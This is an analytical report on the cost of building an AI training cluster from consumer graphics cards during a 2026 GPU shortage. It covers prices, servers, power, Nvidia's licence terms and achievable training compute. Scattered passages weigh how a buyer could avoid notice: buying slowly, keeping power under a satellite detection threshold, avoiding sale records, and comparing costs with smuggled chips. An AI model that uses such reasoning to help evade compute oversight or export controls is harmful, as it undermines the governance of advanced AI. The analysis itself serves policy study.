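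Supply grew under that pressure. Manufacturers shipped 12.7 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2021, 25.7 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a Jon Peddie Research release reposted on TechPowerUp. The increase was about 2.6 million cards, or 260 times what the buyer wants. Shipments peaked at 13.4 million in the first quarter of 2022.

Manufacturers raised output by about a quarter in a year when customers were willing to pay far above list price. That increase doesn't show how many cards miners bought, because gamers were also buying more during the pandemic, and miners could outbid gamers for cards without any rise in the total.

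The industry is now less able to increase supply when demand rises. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments fell while prices were rising, because AI data centres were competing for the same memory and other components. If one buyer wanted an extra 10,000 cards, most would have to be cards that other people would otherwise have bought.

A simple model of the effect on price assumes that supply is fixed and that the other customers together spend the same amount on the card whatever it costs. If the buyer takes 5 per cent of a month's supply, the price rises by about 5 per cent. Taking 27 per cent would raise it by 37 per cent, because the other customers would be spending the same money on only 73 per cent of the cards. Spreading the purchases over six months cuts the increase to between 1 and 5 per cent. The effect could be larger if other customers keep buying as the price rises, as they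 did in early 2026, when sales of high-end cards went up along with prices. Buying slowly saves the buyer money and reduces the chance that someone notices, but it also exposes the plan to changes in the market.

### The shortage of 2026

Graphics card prices were close to normal in September 2025, when the cheapest RTX 5090 cost about an eighth more than its list price of $1,999. By the end of that year, Peddie was already blaming memory costs and US tariffs for weaker sales. Memory makers were diverting supply to data centres, and in 2026 graphics cards became more expensive, along with other products that contain memory chips.

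Peddie reported that high-end sales at first "spiked as prices increased" in the second quarter of 2026. He suggested that people were rushing to buy before prices rose further, with the war in Iran also pushing up costs. The sales figures fit this theory about buyers' motives. By June the median price of an RTX 5090 was $4,299.

On 1 September the cheapest one in the United States cost $4,999. The prices of the other models had risen much less. The RTX 5080 cost $1,549, 55 per cent above list, and the RTX 5070 Ti cost $1,119, 49 per cent above list. Tom's Hardware attributed the increases to components going to enterprise customers for AI, and reported that the price of ordinary computer memory had risen 500 per cent in a year.

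Most of the RTX 5090's $3,000 price rise probably reflects scarcity of the card itself, whose chip Nvidia can also sell to businesses, rather than higher memory prices. The effect of memory can be estimated from the RTX 5060 Ti, a cheaper card that comes with either 8 or 16 GB. The larger version cost $49 more at launch and $261 more on 1 September, so the price of the extra 8 GB rose by $212. At that rate, memory would account for about $420 of the increase in a card with 16 GB, which is most of the RTX 5080's $550 rise and more than the RTX 5070 Ti's entire $370 rise. For the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, it would account for about $850. Shop prices are only a loose guide to costs, but $850 is far below $3,000.

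By 14 September, large US online retailers had almost none of their own stock of the card left, and third-party sellers on Newegg and Amazon were mostly asking between $6,500 and $9,500. The cheapest offer was $6,395, more than a quarter above the lowest price two weeks earlier.

In October, rumours spread that Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* traced them to hongxing2020, an account that posts graphics-card leaks and had quoted a notice from an unnamed factory. A second leaker repeated the claim. The magazine marked the claim as unverified, and Nvidia did not respond to its questions. The story was plausible because Nvidia earns more from the same chip design in its professional RTX PRO 6000, which was selling for about $15,000.

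A denial followed about a week later, also second-hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*, Jeff Fisher, a senior vice-president at Nvidia, told the Taiwanese site 4Gamers that supply was constrained but production had not ended and shipments would continue. Tom's Hardware found no cards at Best Buy, Micro Center or Nvidia's own store. Third-party sellers on Amazon were asking about $8,500, and Newegg had offers at about $7,300, probably from sellers in China.

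Some stock returned in November. On the 15th, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that Newegg itself was selling and shipping 11 of the 21 models on its site, with prices starting at $6,599. This is consistent with Fisher's reported statement, but also with a halt in production. Tom's Hardware had pointed out in October that board makers' and distributors' inventories could keep the card on sale for some time after Nvidia stopped supplying chips. Only several more months of steady supply would rule out a halt.

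German prices began to fall at the end of November. Hardwareluxx, a German hardware site, found the cheapest RTX 5090s at €7,176 on 30 November, with individual models 10 to 19 per cent below their highs of the previous two weeks. RTX 5080 prices had also begun to fall, but RTX 5070 Ti prices had not. The site could not tell whether this was a brief correction or a sign that most people willing to pay such prices had already done so. One model, MSI's Gaming Trio, had risen from €2,249 in September 2025 to €4,850 a year later and €8,649 at its November peak.

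By then the shortage was showing in the shipment figures. Jon Peddie Research attributed the weak third quarter to AI demand for memory and components, purchases that customers had brought forward, low inventories at PC makers and a lack of new products, according to a summary of its 30 November report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Shipments of data-centre GPU boards grew by 29 per cent in the same quarter.

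### Dollars per H100-equivalent

Dividing each price by 0.21 gives the cost of compute. The last column shows the same price multiplied by 10,000, with no bulk discount and no increase from the buyer's own demand.

| Date | US price of an RTX 5090 | Dollars per H100-equivalent | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, January 2025 | $1,999 | $9,400 | $20 million |
| September 2025, lowest | $2,250 | $10,600 | $22.5 million |
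| June 2026, median | $4,299 | $20,300 | $43 million |
| 1 September 2026, lowest | $4,999 | $23,600 | $50 million |
| 14 September 2026, lowest, outside sellers | $6,395 | $30,200 | $64 million |
| October 2026, Newegg, outside sellers | $7,300 | $34,500 | $73 million |
| 15 November 2026, lowest | $6,599 | $31,200 | $66 million |

The German price of €7,176 includes 19 per cent value-added tax, which a business can usually reclaim. Without the tax, the card cost about €6,030, or roughly $7,000 at the early September exchange rate, so the buyer would have saved nothing by going to Germany.

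The two smaller cards, the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti, became much better value than the RTX 5090. At list price, all three cost similar amounts per H100-equivalent, with the RTX 5080 at $8,800 and the RTX 5070 Ti at $8,400. On 1 September 2026, the RTX 5080 cost $13,600 per H100-equivalent and the RTX 5070 Ti $12,600, a little over half as much as the RTX 5090.

Prices for data-centre chips are harder to find because most buyers negotiate them privately. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the H100 at more than $20,000. Epoch AI lists two large smuggling cases, of 5,600 and 10,000 H100s, which both work out at $25,000 per chip at the manufacturer's price. A reasonable range for the H100 is therefore $20,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent.

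Newer chips cost more each but less per unit of compute. You and colleagues give prices of $22,000 to $25,000 for AMD's MI350X and $25,000 to $30,000 for its MI355X, which compete with Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell chips. If they match Blackwell's 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, their compute costs about $9,000 to $12,000 per H100-equivalent. The best available figures for Nvidia's Blackwell chips come from two more of Epoch's smuggling cases, in which most of the chips were B200s. Dividing the manufacturers' prices by the compute gives about $15,000 and $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Those prices appear to include the servers, so the chips alone would cost less.

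These data-centre prices all date from 2025 or earlier, and the demand that made RTX 5090s sell out may have raised them since. Comparing them with gaming-card prices from late 2026 may therefore make gaming cards look somewhat worse value than they are.

### Has the price advantage survived?

In 2024 IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. As a check on the second claim, the table shows the price of data-centre compute divided by the price of gaming compute. A value above 1 means the gaming card is cheaper for its speed.

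| Gaming card and price | Advantage over an H100 at $20,000–25,000 | Advantage over new AMD chips at $9,000–12,000 per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti, list ($749) | 2.4–3.0 | 1.1–1.4 |
| RTX 5070 Ti, 1 September 2026 ($1,119) | 1.6–2.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| RTX 5080, list ($999) | 2.3–2.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| RTX 5080, 1 September 2026 ($1,549) | 1.5–1.8 | 0.7–0.9 |
| RTX 5090, list ($1,999) | 2.1–2.6 | 1.0–1.3 |
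| RTX 5090, 1 September 2026 ($4,999) | 0.8–1.1 | 0.4–0.5 |
| RTX 5090, 15 November 2026 ($6,599) | 0.6–0.8 | 0.3–0.4 |

The RTX 5090 has lost its cost advantage. By mid-November it cost more per unit of training compute than an H100 and about three times as much as AMD's new chips. Rising data-centre chip prices are unlikely to reverse this. With the RTX 5090 at $6,599, an H100 would have to cost about $94,000 for the card to regain a threefold advantage.

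The RTX 5090 is no longer cheaper per unit of compute than the RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's professional card with the same chip design. At $15,000, the RTX PRO 6000 costs about $29,500 per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the RTX 5090, and has 96 GB of memory. For a buyer who needs 32-bit totals and can buy either card openly, the RTX 5090 has little advantage beyond its lower price per card.

On 1 September, the RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti still had part of their advantage over the H100, offering 1.5 to 2 times as much compute per dollar, and each card cost less than a tenth as much. Compared with the newest data-centre chips, they offered the same compute per dollar or slightly less. For the RTX 5070 Ti to have a threefold advantage, data-centre compute would have to cost about $38,000 per H100-equivalent.

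All the figures above assume that the cards accumulate sums in 32-bit precision. For work that tolerates 16-bit accumulation, every advantage in the table doubles. The RTX 5090's advantage over an H100 at list price would then be a factor of 4.2 to 5.3, which is inside IAPS's range. The RTX 5070 Ti and 5080 would still have been at or near the lower half of that range in September 2026, with factors of about 3 to 4, while the RTX 5090 would have been at 1.3 to 1.6 in November. So the claim still holds for the mid-range cards on work that tolerates 16-bit accumulation, provided the alternative is an H100.

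Gaming cards can also keep their price advantage for a buyer who cannot purchase data-centre chips legally. In three of Epoch's smuggling cases, resale prices in China ranged from about $48,000 to $51,500 per chip, mostly for H100s. Compared with those chips, an RTX 5070 Ti at the US price of September 2026 offers about 4 times as much compute per dollar, and an RTX 5090 at November's price about 1.5 times as much. But smuggled compute has also become cheaper. According to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch cites, Chinese dealers sold more than $1 billion of chips from April to July 2025, over half of them B200s. By Epoch's conversion, they sold for roughly $23,000 per H100-equivalent, which cuts the RTX 5070 Ti's advantage to 1.8 times. Gaming cards may also be priced differently in China than in US shops.

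### The cheapest way to buy 2,100 H100-equivalents

During the shortage in mid-November 2026, 10,000 RTX 5090s would have cost $66 million at the lowest advertised price, compared with $20 million at list price. Buying them all within a single month might have pushed the price up by 5 to 37 per cent, bringing the total to between $70 million and $90 million.

About 23,800 RTX 5070 Ti cards provide the same arithmetic speed as 2,100 H100s, and they would have cost $27 million at the price of 1 September. Matching that speed with the RTX 5080 takes about 18,500 cards, which cost $29 million. Although more RTX 5070 Tis are needed, they need not be harder to find, because about 560,000 ship in an average month under the assumed sales mix, and 23,800 is 4 per cent of that. A buyer free to purchase data-centre chips would pay $42 million to $53 million for the H100s, or about $20 million to $25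 million for the same compute in AMD's newest chips.

These prices cover only the cards and chips. Buying RTX 5070 Tis instead of RTX 5090s at their November price would save $39 million, but part of that would go on extra servers, because the buyer would need more than twice as many cards, each with only 16 GB of memory.

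## What a whole cluster costs to buy and run

At mid-November 2026 prices, the hardware for a working cluster of 10,000 RTX 5090s would have cost about $93 million, including $66 million for the cards. A new building with enough power and cooling would have added about $80 million. At list price, the cards would have cost only $20 million, but almost everything else would have cost the same.

### What the buyer needs besides the cards

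A graphics card needs a host computer to feed it data and store the results. AI servers usually hold eight cards. An eight-card server has one or two processors, a few hundred gigabytes of memory, storage, and power supplies that can deliver more than 5 kW. Board makers design the RTX 5090's large cooler for a roomy PC case, so fitting eight of the cards into one server takes extension cables, a special chassis or replacement coolers.

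To connect the servers, the buyer needs network cards, cables and switches. The site needs transformers, cooling equipment and floor space, and someone has to replace the parts that fail. The estimates for all four cluster sizes below use the same assumptions:

- A server costs $15,000 without its eight cards.
- Networking costs $3,000 per server.
- Spare parts add 5 per cent to the cost of the hardware.
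- Each card draws 575 W and each host 1,000 W, so a full server draws 5.6 kW, or 700 W per card.
- Cooling and electrical losses add 30 per cent to the power draw.
- A new site costs $11.7 million per megawatt of server power.
- Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the cluster draws 71 per cent of its peak on average.

The figures for servers, networking and spares are rough assumptions, while the others come from published estimates. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) allows 1,000 W for everything except the cards in a server with eight RTX 3090s, then adds about 29 per cent for cooling, which brings the total to 4.9 kW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) likewise puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. The electricity price and average load come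 from Epoch AI's cost model of a large American data centre.

The building cost is a 2025 industry estimate cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction in China at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt, which would reduce the building cost for 7 MW of servers from $82 million to about $42 million. A buyer who already owns a suitable hall would pay even less.

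The server price is the most uncertain of the hardware assumptions. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2017, in 16 refurbished servers. In March 2026 the chips cost $50 to $60 each and the whole system about $22,000, which leaves under $1,000 per server for the servers and switches. A patient buyer might therefore spend much less than $15,000 on each host. But those servers are as old as the chips, and there may not be 1,250 on the market that can each take eight modern gaming cards. If hosts and networking together cost $1,000 to $28,000 per server, the hardware for a 10,000-card cluster would cost about $70 million to $106 million.

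### Why the usual multiplier misleads

Analysts often skip the itemised list and multiply the price of the chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, use two factors:

cluster hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23

The first factor covers the rest of the server. Cottier and colleagues compared the price of Nvidia's DGX servers with that of eight chips bought separately and got ratios of 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. They used the average of these ratios for other chips. The second factor covers the network between servers, which they put at 19 per cent of the total cost, so the factor is 100 ÷ (100 − 19) = 1.23. Together the two factors roughly double the price of the chips.

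Even for data-centre chips, the result is approximate. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) gives prices of about $150,000 for a DGX-1 server and just over $9,000 for a V100, which imply a first factor of about 2.1 instead of 1.69. Pilz and colleagues use the same method, with a 15 per cent discount for bulk purchases, and estimate that the true cost lies within a factor of three of their figure in 90 per cent of cases.

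The method works worse for gaming cards because the price of a host depends little on the price of the cards in it. With RTX 5090s at list price, the first factor gives $10,000 for the rest of an eight-card server. At the November price, it gives $34,000 for the same equipment. The factor also includes things a gaming cluster doesn't have, such as the NVLink switches inside a DGX and Nvidia's profit on the complete server.

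DumpsterCluster's builders paid $32,000 for the whole system in 2024, or 1.25 times the price of its chips, which cost about $200 each. By March 2026 the ratio had risen to about 3, because the chips had become much cheaper while the other parts had apparently more than doubled in price. Each server holds 256 GB of memory, so higher memory prices may explain part of that increase.

The multiplier usually underestimates the cost of a cluster built from cheap cards, because each card does less computing and the buyer needs more hosts, cables and floor space for the same total. A $15,000 host adds about $1,900 per H100-equivalent when it holds eight H100s, $8,900 when it holds eight RTX 5090s, and about $21,000 when it holds eight RTX 5070 Tis.

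The extra servers needed for smaller cards largely cancel the saving from buying them. The 23,800 RTX 5070 Tis that match 10,000 RTX 5090s would have cost $27 million at the price of 1 September 2026, and the multiplier gives $54 million for the complete hardware. But they need 2,975 servers instead of 1,250, which brings the itemised cost to $84 million including spares. That is only $9 million less than for the RTX 5090s, although the cards are $39 million cheaper. The servers would also draw 10.1 MW instead of 7 MW, adding $36 million to the cost of a new site. The smaller cards save money only if the buyer already has the building and the electrical capacity, or finds much cheaper hosts.

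Multipliers for power have a similar flaw, but for RTX 5090s they overestimate rather than underestimate. Pilz and colleagues multiply the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the equipment, based on a DGX H100 server. For eight RTX 5090s, that multiplier would allow 4.7 kW for the host and network, nearly five times the figure used here.

### Four cluster sizes

The table uses the lowest US price on 15 November 2026, $6,599 per card. For comparison, the last two rows give the hardware cost of data-centre chips with at least as much compute.

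| | 8 cards | 1,000 cards | 10,000 cards | 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1.7 | 210 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| Cards | $53,000 | $6.6 million | $66 million | $660 million |
| Servers | $15,000 | $1.9 million | $19 million | $188 million |
| Network | none | $0.4 million | $3.8 million | $38 million |
| Spares | none | $0.4 million | $4.4 million | $44 million |
| All hardware | $68,000 | $9.3 million | $93 million | $930 million |
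| All hardware, with cards at list price | $31,000 | $4.5 million | $45 million | $450 million |
| New site | none | $8.2 million | $82 million | $820 million |
| Peak power with cooling | 7.3 kW | 0.91 MW | 9.1 MW | 91 MW |
| Electricity per year | $3,800 | $0.47 million | $4.7 million | $47 million |
| Same compute in H100s | $66,000–82,000 | $8.5–10.6 million | $85–106 million | $850 million–1.06 billion |
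| Same compute in GB200 racks | not sold this small | $6 million | $36 million | $351 million |

The H100 row uses Cottier and colleagues' factors with a chip price of $20,000 to $25,000. At the smallest size, it covers two H100s and their share of a server. A GB200 rack holds 72 of Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, and costs $3 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

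A server with eight cards fits in an office or a garage. The main difficulty is power. The server draws 5.6 kW before cooling, and an ordinary American wall circuit carries about 1.8 kW, so the owner would need several circuits or a heavier one. A household would also pay more per kilowatt-hour than the industrial rate in the table, perhaps twice as much.

A cluster of 1,000 cards needs 125 servers and a small industrial site. It draws 0.9 MW, about as much as 750 American homes. One or two technicians could probably keep it running.

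A cluster of 10,000 cards needs 1,250 servers, which fill more than 400 racks at three servers per rack. The same compute in GB200s takes 12 racks. Ten technicians at $100,000 each would add $1 million a year. The site would draw 9.1 MW, just below the 10 MW above which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably identify an AI data centre. An H100 site drawing that much power would hold nearly three times as much compute, so a gaming cluster kept in one place would become visible to satellites at a much smaller amount of compute.

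An ordinary buyer could not plausibly obtain 100,000 cards. That is more than half a month's world supply if RTX 5090s make up 5 per cent of graphics card sales, and 22 per cent of a year's supply if they make up 1 per cent. Large American retailers had almost no stock of their own in autumn 2026, so the $930 million in the table is notional. A government, or a company with a direct supply contract, might be able to buy that many over a year or more, but nobody could do so through shops without raising the price.

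### The mistake of counting only the cards

The most common error in these estimates is to count only the price of the cards. At list price, 10,000 cards cost $20 million. Servers, network and spares raise the total to $45 million, and a new site raises it to $127 million, more than six times the cost of the cards alone. At November's price, the three totals are $66 million, $93 million and $175 million. The error is proportionally smaller when cards are expensive, because they make up more of the total.

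The cards' rated power draw also understates what the whole cluster needs. The cards are rated at 5.75 MW in total, but the hosts raise the total to 7 MW and cooling raises it to 9.1 MW. An official who looks for a 6 MW site would underestimate the electrical connection by more than a third.

Published cost comparisons sometimes leave out the host as well. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates how soon an RTX 5090 pays for itself compared with buying the same output from commercial AI services. At 30 million tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word), it takes between 4 and 292 days, depending on the service. The calculation prices a one-card system at $2,000 and a two-card system at $4,000, which covers the cards at list price but not the computer. Replacing $2,000 with November's $6,599 raises the range to between 13 and about 960 days.

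### The same compute in data-centre chips

In November 2026, hardware for a cluster of RTX 5090s cost about as much as for an equally fast cluster of H100s. At list price, the RTX 5090 hardware would cost roughly half as much. Most of this advantage disappears if the buyer has to pay for a site, because the gaming cards need more than twice as much server power.

| System with about 2,100 H100-equivalents | Hardware | Site and other costs | Total | Peak power | Electricity per year |
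|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 RTX 5090s, November 2026 | $93 million | $82 million | $175 million | 9.1 MW | $4.7 million |
| 10,000 RTX 5090s, list price | $45 million | $82 million | $127 million | 9.1 MW | $4.7 million |
| 2,100 H100s | $85–106 million | $35 million | $120–141 million | 3.3 MW | $1.7 million |
| 12 GB200 racks | $36 million | $18 million | $54 million | 2.3 MW | $1.2 million |

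The power figures for the data-centre chips use Pilz and colleagues' formula, which adds only 10 per cent for cooling and electrical losses because specialised AI sites are efficient. The total for the racks comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, which estimates an all-in cost of $4.5 million per rack. The rack itself accounts for two-thirds of that and the building for only 5 per cent. The paper also estimates operating costs of $190,000 a year per rack, or about $2.3 million for 12 racks, which is half of what electricity alone would cost for the gaming cluster.

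A buyer who can legally purchase new data-centre chips therefore has little reason to build a large cluster from gaming cards. The rack prices date from January 2026 or earlier and have probably changed. But even if they doubled, the racks would cost less than the RTX 5090 cluster at list price, with site costs included for both. The gaming cluster makes more sense for someone who can't buy the racks, already has cards or a powered building, or wants to avoid the records that a sale of data-centre chips creates.

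Old data-centre chips are a cheaper alternative for that buyer. Nvidia rated the V100 at 125 TFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so the 128 chips in *DumpsterCluster* equal about 16 H100s. At $22,000, the cluster works out at about $1,400 per H100-equivalent, compared with $44,000 for the RTX 5090 cluster's hardware in November. Matching 10,000 RTX 5090s would take about 16,600 V100s, and an order of that size could exhaust the second-hand supply or sharply raise its price. The V100 also lacks BF16 and the newer 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so it is less suited to work that uses them.

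Frontier companies build at a much larger scale. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and required 300 MW. That is $35,000 and 1.5 kW per chip, compared with $44,000 and 4.3 kW per H100-equivalent for the RTX 5090 cluster. Matching Colossus with RTX 5090s would take about 950,000 cards and 860 MW, and would use more than 40 per cent of a year's production if the card has a 5 per cent share of sales.

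The largest sites have grown since. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, about 330 times that of the 10,000-card cluster. For sites of this kind, Epoch estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else. At $14 billion per gigawatt, the buyer's 7 MW site would cost $98 million instead of $82 million, excluding computing hardware.

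The equipment's lifespan can affect these costs more than the price of electricity does. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt GB200 site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, rising to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody has published comparable figures for thousands of gaming cards under continuous load, so the 5 per cent allowance for spares could easily be too low.

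### Buying or renting

*Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model trained on RTX 5090s for less than $5,090. It priced the card at $0.31 an hour in August 2026. Three months later, buying one card cost more than the model's entire training budget.

At that rate, renting a card for a year costs about $2,700. An owner with a free building pays about $470 for electricity and so saves $2,240 a year. The card and its share of the server, network and spares cost $9,300 at November's price, which gives a break-even time of:

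$9,300 ÷ $2,240 per year = 4.1 years of continuous use

At list price, the break-even time falls to two years. An owner who also has to pay for a site and staff would need nearly nine years at November's price and four years at list price. Epoch's model treats 13 per cent of a building's cost as a yearly expense, to cover wear and a return on the money invested. That adds about $1,100 a year per card, and staff add another $100. Selling the cards afterwards would shorten the break-even time, perhaps by a lot if the shortage continued.

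The rental price may have risen along with the price of the cards. The rental price is consistent with owners having bought their cards near list price. At Epoch's yearly rates of 24 per cent for computing hardware and 13 per cent for buildings, a card costs $0.31 an hour if bought at list price and $0.44 if bought in November. Owners who have to replace their cards at late-2026 prices will probably charge more.

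Renting is far cheaper than buying for a single project. Renting ten thousand cards for 90 days would cost $6.7 million at the August rate, while buying the hardware would cost $93 million. The gap is similar for data-centre chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run used up only $40 million in hardware value and energy.

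Owners of data-centre chips can recover their money much faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* finds that a GB200 rack pays for itself in around a year at on-demand rental prices. If the rack is always in use, this implies a rent of about $3 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is twice the rate for RTX 5090s.

Gaming cards are hard to rent in large numbers or in secret. Few providers are likely to have 10,000 connected RTX 5090s to offer, and a customer who combines many small providers has to rely on slow links between them. A provider can also see who is paying and disconnect them. Wanting to hide, or expecting a future rule to cut off access, may alone be enough for a buyer to accept the extra cost of owning the cards.

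### Clusters built from consumer hardware

The US Air Force built its Condor Cluster from PlayStation 3 consoles, 168 GPUs and 84 servers that directed traffic between them. The cluster opened in Rome, New York, in December 2010. Littell (2010), in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, gives 1,760 consoles, while another Air Force article by Graham (2010) gives 1,716. According to Popular Science's *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010), the system performed 500 trillion operations a second and cost about $2 million. The Air Force put that at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of an equivalent conventional machine.

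Consoles sold for about $300 at the time, so the PlayStations would have accounted for only about a quarter of the $2 million. The project also depended on Sony's cooperation. GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s* reports that the engineers got older consoles directly from Sony because the newer Slim model was unsuitable. The project needed to run another operating system, which the Slim could not do.

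Cryptocurrency miners have worked at a far larger scale. In August 2021 the German company Northern Data agreed to buy a mining company that owned about 223,000 AMD and Nvidia cards in more than 24,000 servers. DatacenterDynamics puts the price at €365 million ($429 million at the time), nearly half of it in shares. That is about $1,900 per card, including the servers. AIwire's *Northern Data Acquires Server Systems with Some 223,000 GPUs from Block.one* (2021) lists sites in Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany. Neither article gives the card models, so some may not have been gaming cards.

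Genesis Mining appears to have claimed even more. Superuser's *From cryptocurrency mining to public GPU cloud* credits the company with over a million GPUs for mining and data centres in more than 15 countries, but gives no independent count. Some miners later moved into AI. CoreWeave, now a large provider of AI computing, began by mining Ethereum and was once the biggest Ethereum miner in the United States, according to Runtime.

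These farms are evidence that a private company can house, power and cool 200,000 cards. They are weaker evidence about the cost of an AI cluster, because mining cards work almost independently and can run on a basic host with an ordinary internet connection, while cards that train one model have to exchange large amounts of data. Northern Data's servers were better equipped than most mining machines, and the company planned to use them for general high-performance computing.

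A widely reported AI purchase was much smaller. In August 2023 George Hotz, founder of the driving-software company Comma AI, announced the delivery of "7.38 PFLOPS of compute" in AMD gaming cards, with "exaflops more to come". Tom's Hardware's *Evidence Shows AI-Driven Companies Are Buying up Gaming GPUs* used that figure and a photograph to calculate that he had received about 60 Radeon RX 7900 XTX cards, worth roughly $60,000. That is about 7 H100-equivalents, or enough cards to fill eight servers. The magazine also estimated that he might spend $20 million to $60 million on further cards, but this estimate depended entirely on his promise of more.

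### Nvidia's driver licence

Nvidia's licence for the GeForce driver has excluded use in data centres since late 2017 or early 2018, though reports disagree on the exact date. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the AI hardware company Lambda, dates the change to 30 November 2017. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reported it on 26 December, but The Register found a cached copy of the licence from 31 December without the restriction.

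The original clause allowed one exception, for blockchain processing, which covers cryptocurrency mining. A miner could therefore fill a data centre with GeForce cards but would lose the exception by switching them to AI. Nvidia said it imposed the ban because it hadn't designed the cards for continuous use in hot, crowded racks. That is hard to reconcile with the exception, since mining farms also run cards around the clock. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, suggests that Nvidia wanted AI customers to buy chips that cost nearly $10,000 instead of $700 gaming cards, but was happy to take short-term sales from miners.

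Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 no longer has the blockchain exception. Under this licence, GeForce software may be used only with cards the user owns and is "not licensed for datacenter deployment". The licence also generally prohibits commercial hosting. It forbids users to bypass technical limits in the software, which would cover trying to remove the half-speed restriction on 32-bit sums if that restriction is in the driver. A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the driver and destroy all copies.

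The licence doesn't define a data centre. In 2018 an Nvidia spokesperson told The Register that the term usually meant larger installations, often with many servers in racks, that give many users constant access to GPUs. The company said it did not intend to stop research below that scale. Under this description, the licence would probably allow one server with eight cards in a university office, but a hall of 1,250 servers would almost certainly breach it.

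Nvidia has limited power to enforce the clause, because violating it is a breach of contract rather than a crime. The licence mentions collecting hardware details when a user installs the driver on Windows, but most AI servers run Linux. In 2018, Nvidia's stated policy on learning of a breach was to contact the user and discuss alternatives. According to early reports, the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet was the first that Nvidia told to stop offering servers with its Titan X cards.

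The clause therefore mainly binds companies that operate openly. A cloud provider that advertises RTX 5090s for rent risks its relationship with Nvidia, although the rental prices in *Puro-2B* suggest that some providers accept the risk or have a separate agreement. The clause applies only to GeForce and Titan software, so a buyer who wants to comply can use AMD's Radeon cards or pay for Nvidia's professional ones.

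## What a cluster of consumer cards could train

The buyer's 10,000 RTX 5090s could do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 90 days if they sustained 30 per cent of their peak speed. That is roughly a quarter of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The 30 per cent figure is the least certain part of the calculation, because the best measurements of utilisation come from clusters of 96 cards or fewer.

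### The training-compute formula

training compute = cards × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

10,000 × (209.5 × 10^12) × 0.3 × (7.776 × 10^6) = 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The peak is the speed of dense 16-bit matrix operations with 32-bit accumulation. A 90-day run lasts 7.776 million seconds. Halving the utilisation reduces the total compute as much as losing half the cards.

| Utilisation | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 | Time to match GPT-4 |
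|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 × 10^24 | 8% | 3 years |
| 20% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16% | 18 months |
| 30% | 4.9 × 10^24 | 24% | 12 months |
| 40% | 6.5 × 10^24 | 33% | 9 months |
| 50% | 8.1 × 10^24 | 41% | 7 months |

A second formula gives the compute that a particular language model needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the factor of six is the sum of two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, the same one-to-two ratio as for AlexNet.

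*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-2-70B with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The buyer's cluster could complete that training run in about 15 days at 30 per cent utilisation. In the full 90 days, it could train a model of about 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, at the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

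Training a frontier model would take far more compute. AI companies rarely publish the training compute of their newest models, so the capacity of their sites is a better guide. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. If each ran at 30 per cent of an H100's peak for 90 days, the site would do 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The buyer's cluster would need more than 20 years to do the same. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Epoch AI estimates has the capacity of 690,000 H100s, could do 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the same 90 days.

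### Why a large model slows the cluster down

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. With the widely used AdamW method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes. The weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient, which indicates how to change the weight to reduce the error, takes another 2. A more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and two running averages of past gradients take 8. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the total is:

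70 × 10^9 × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB

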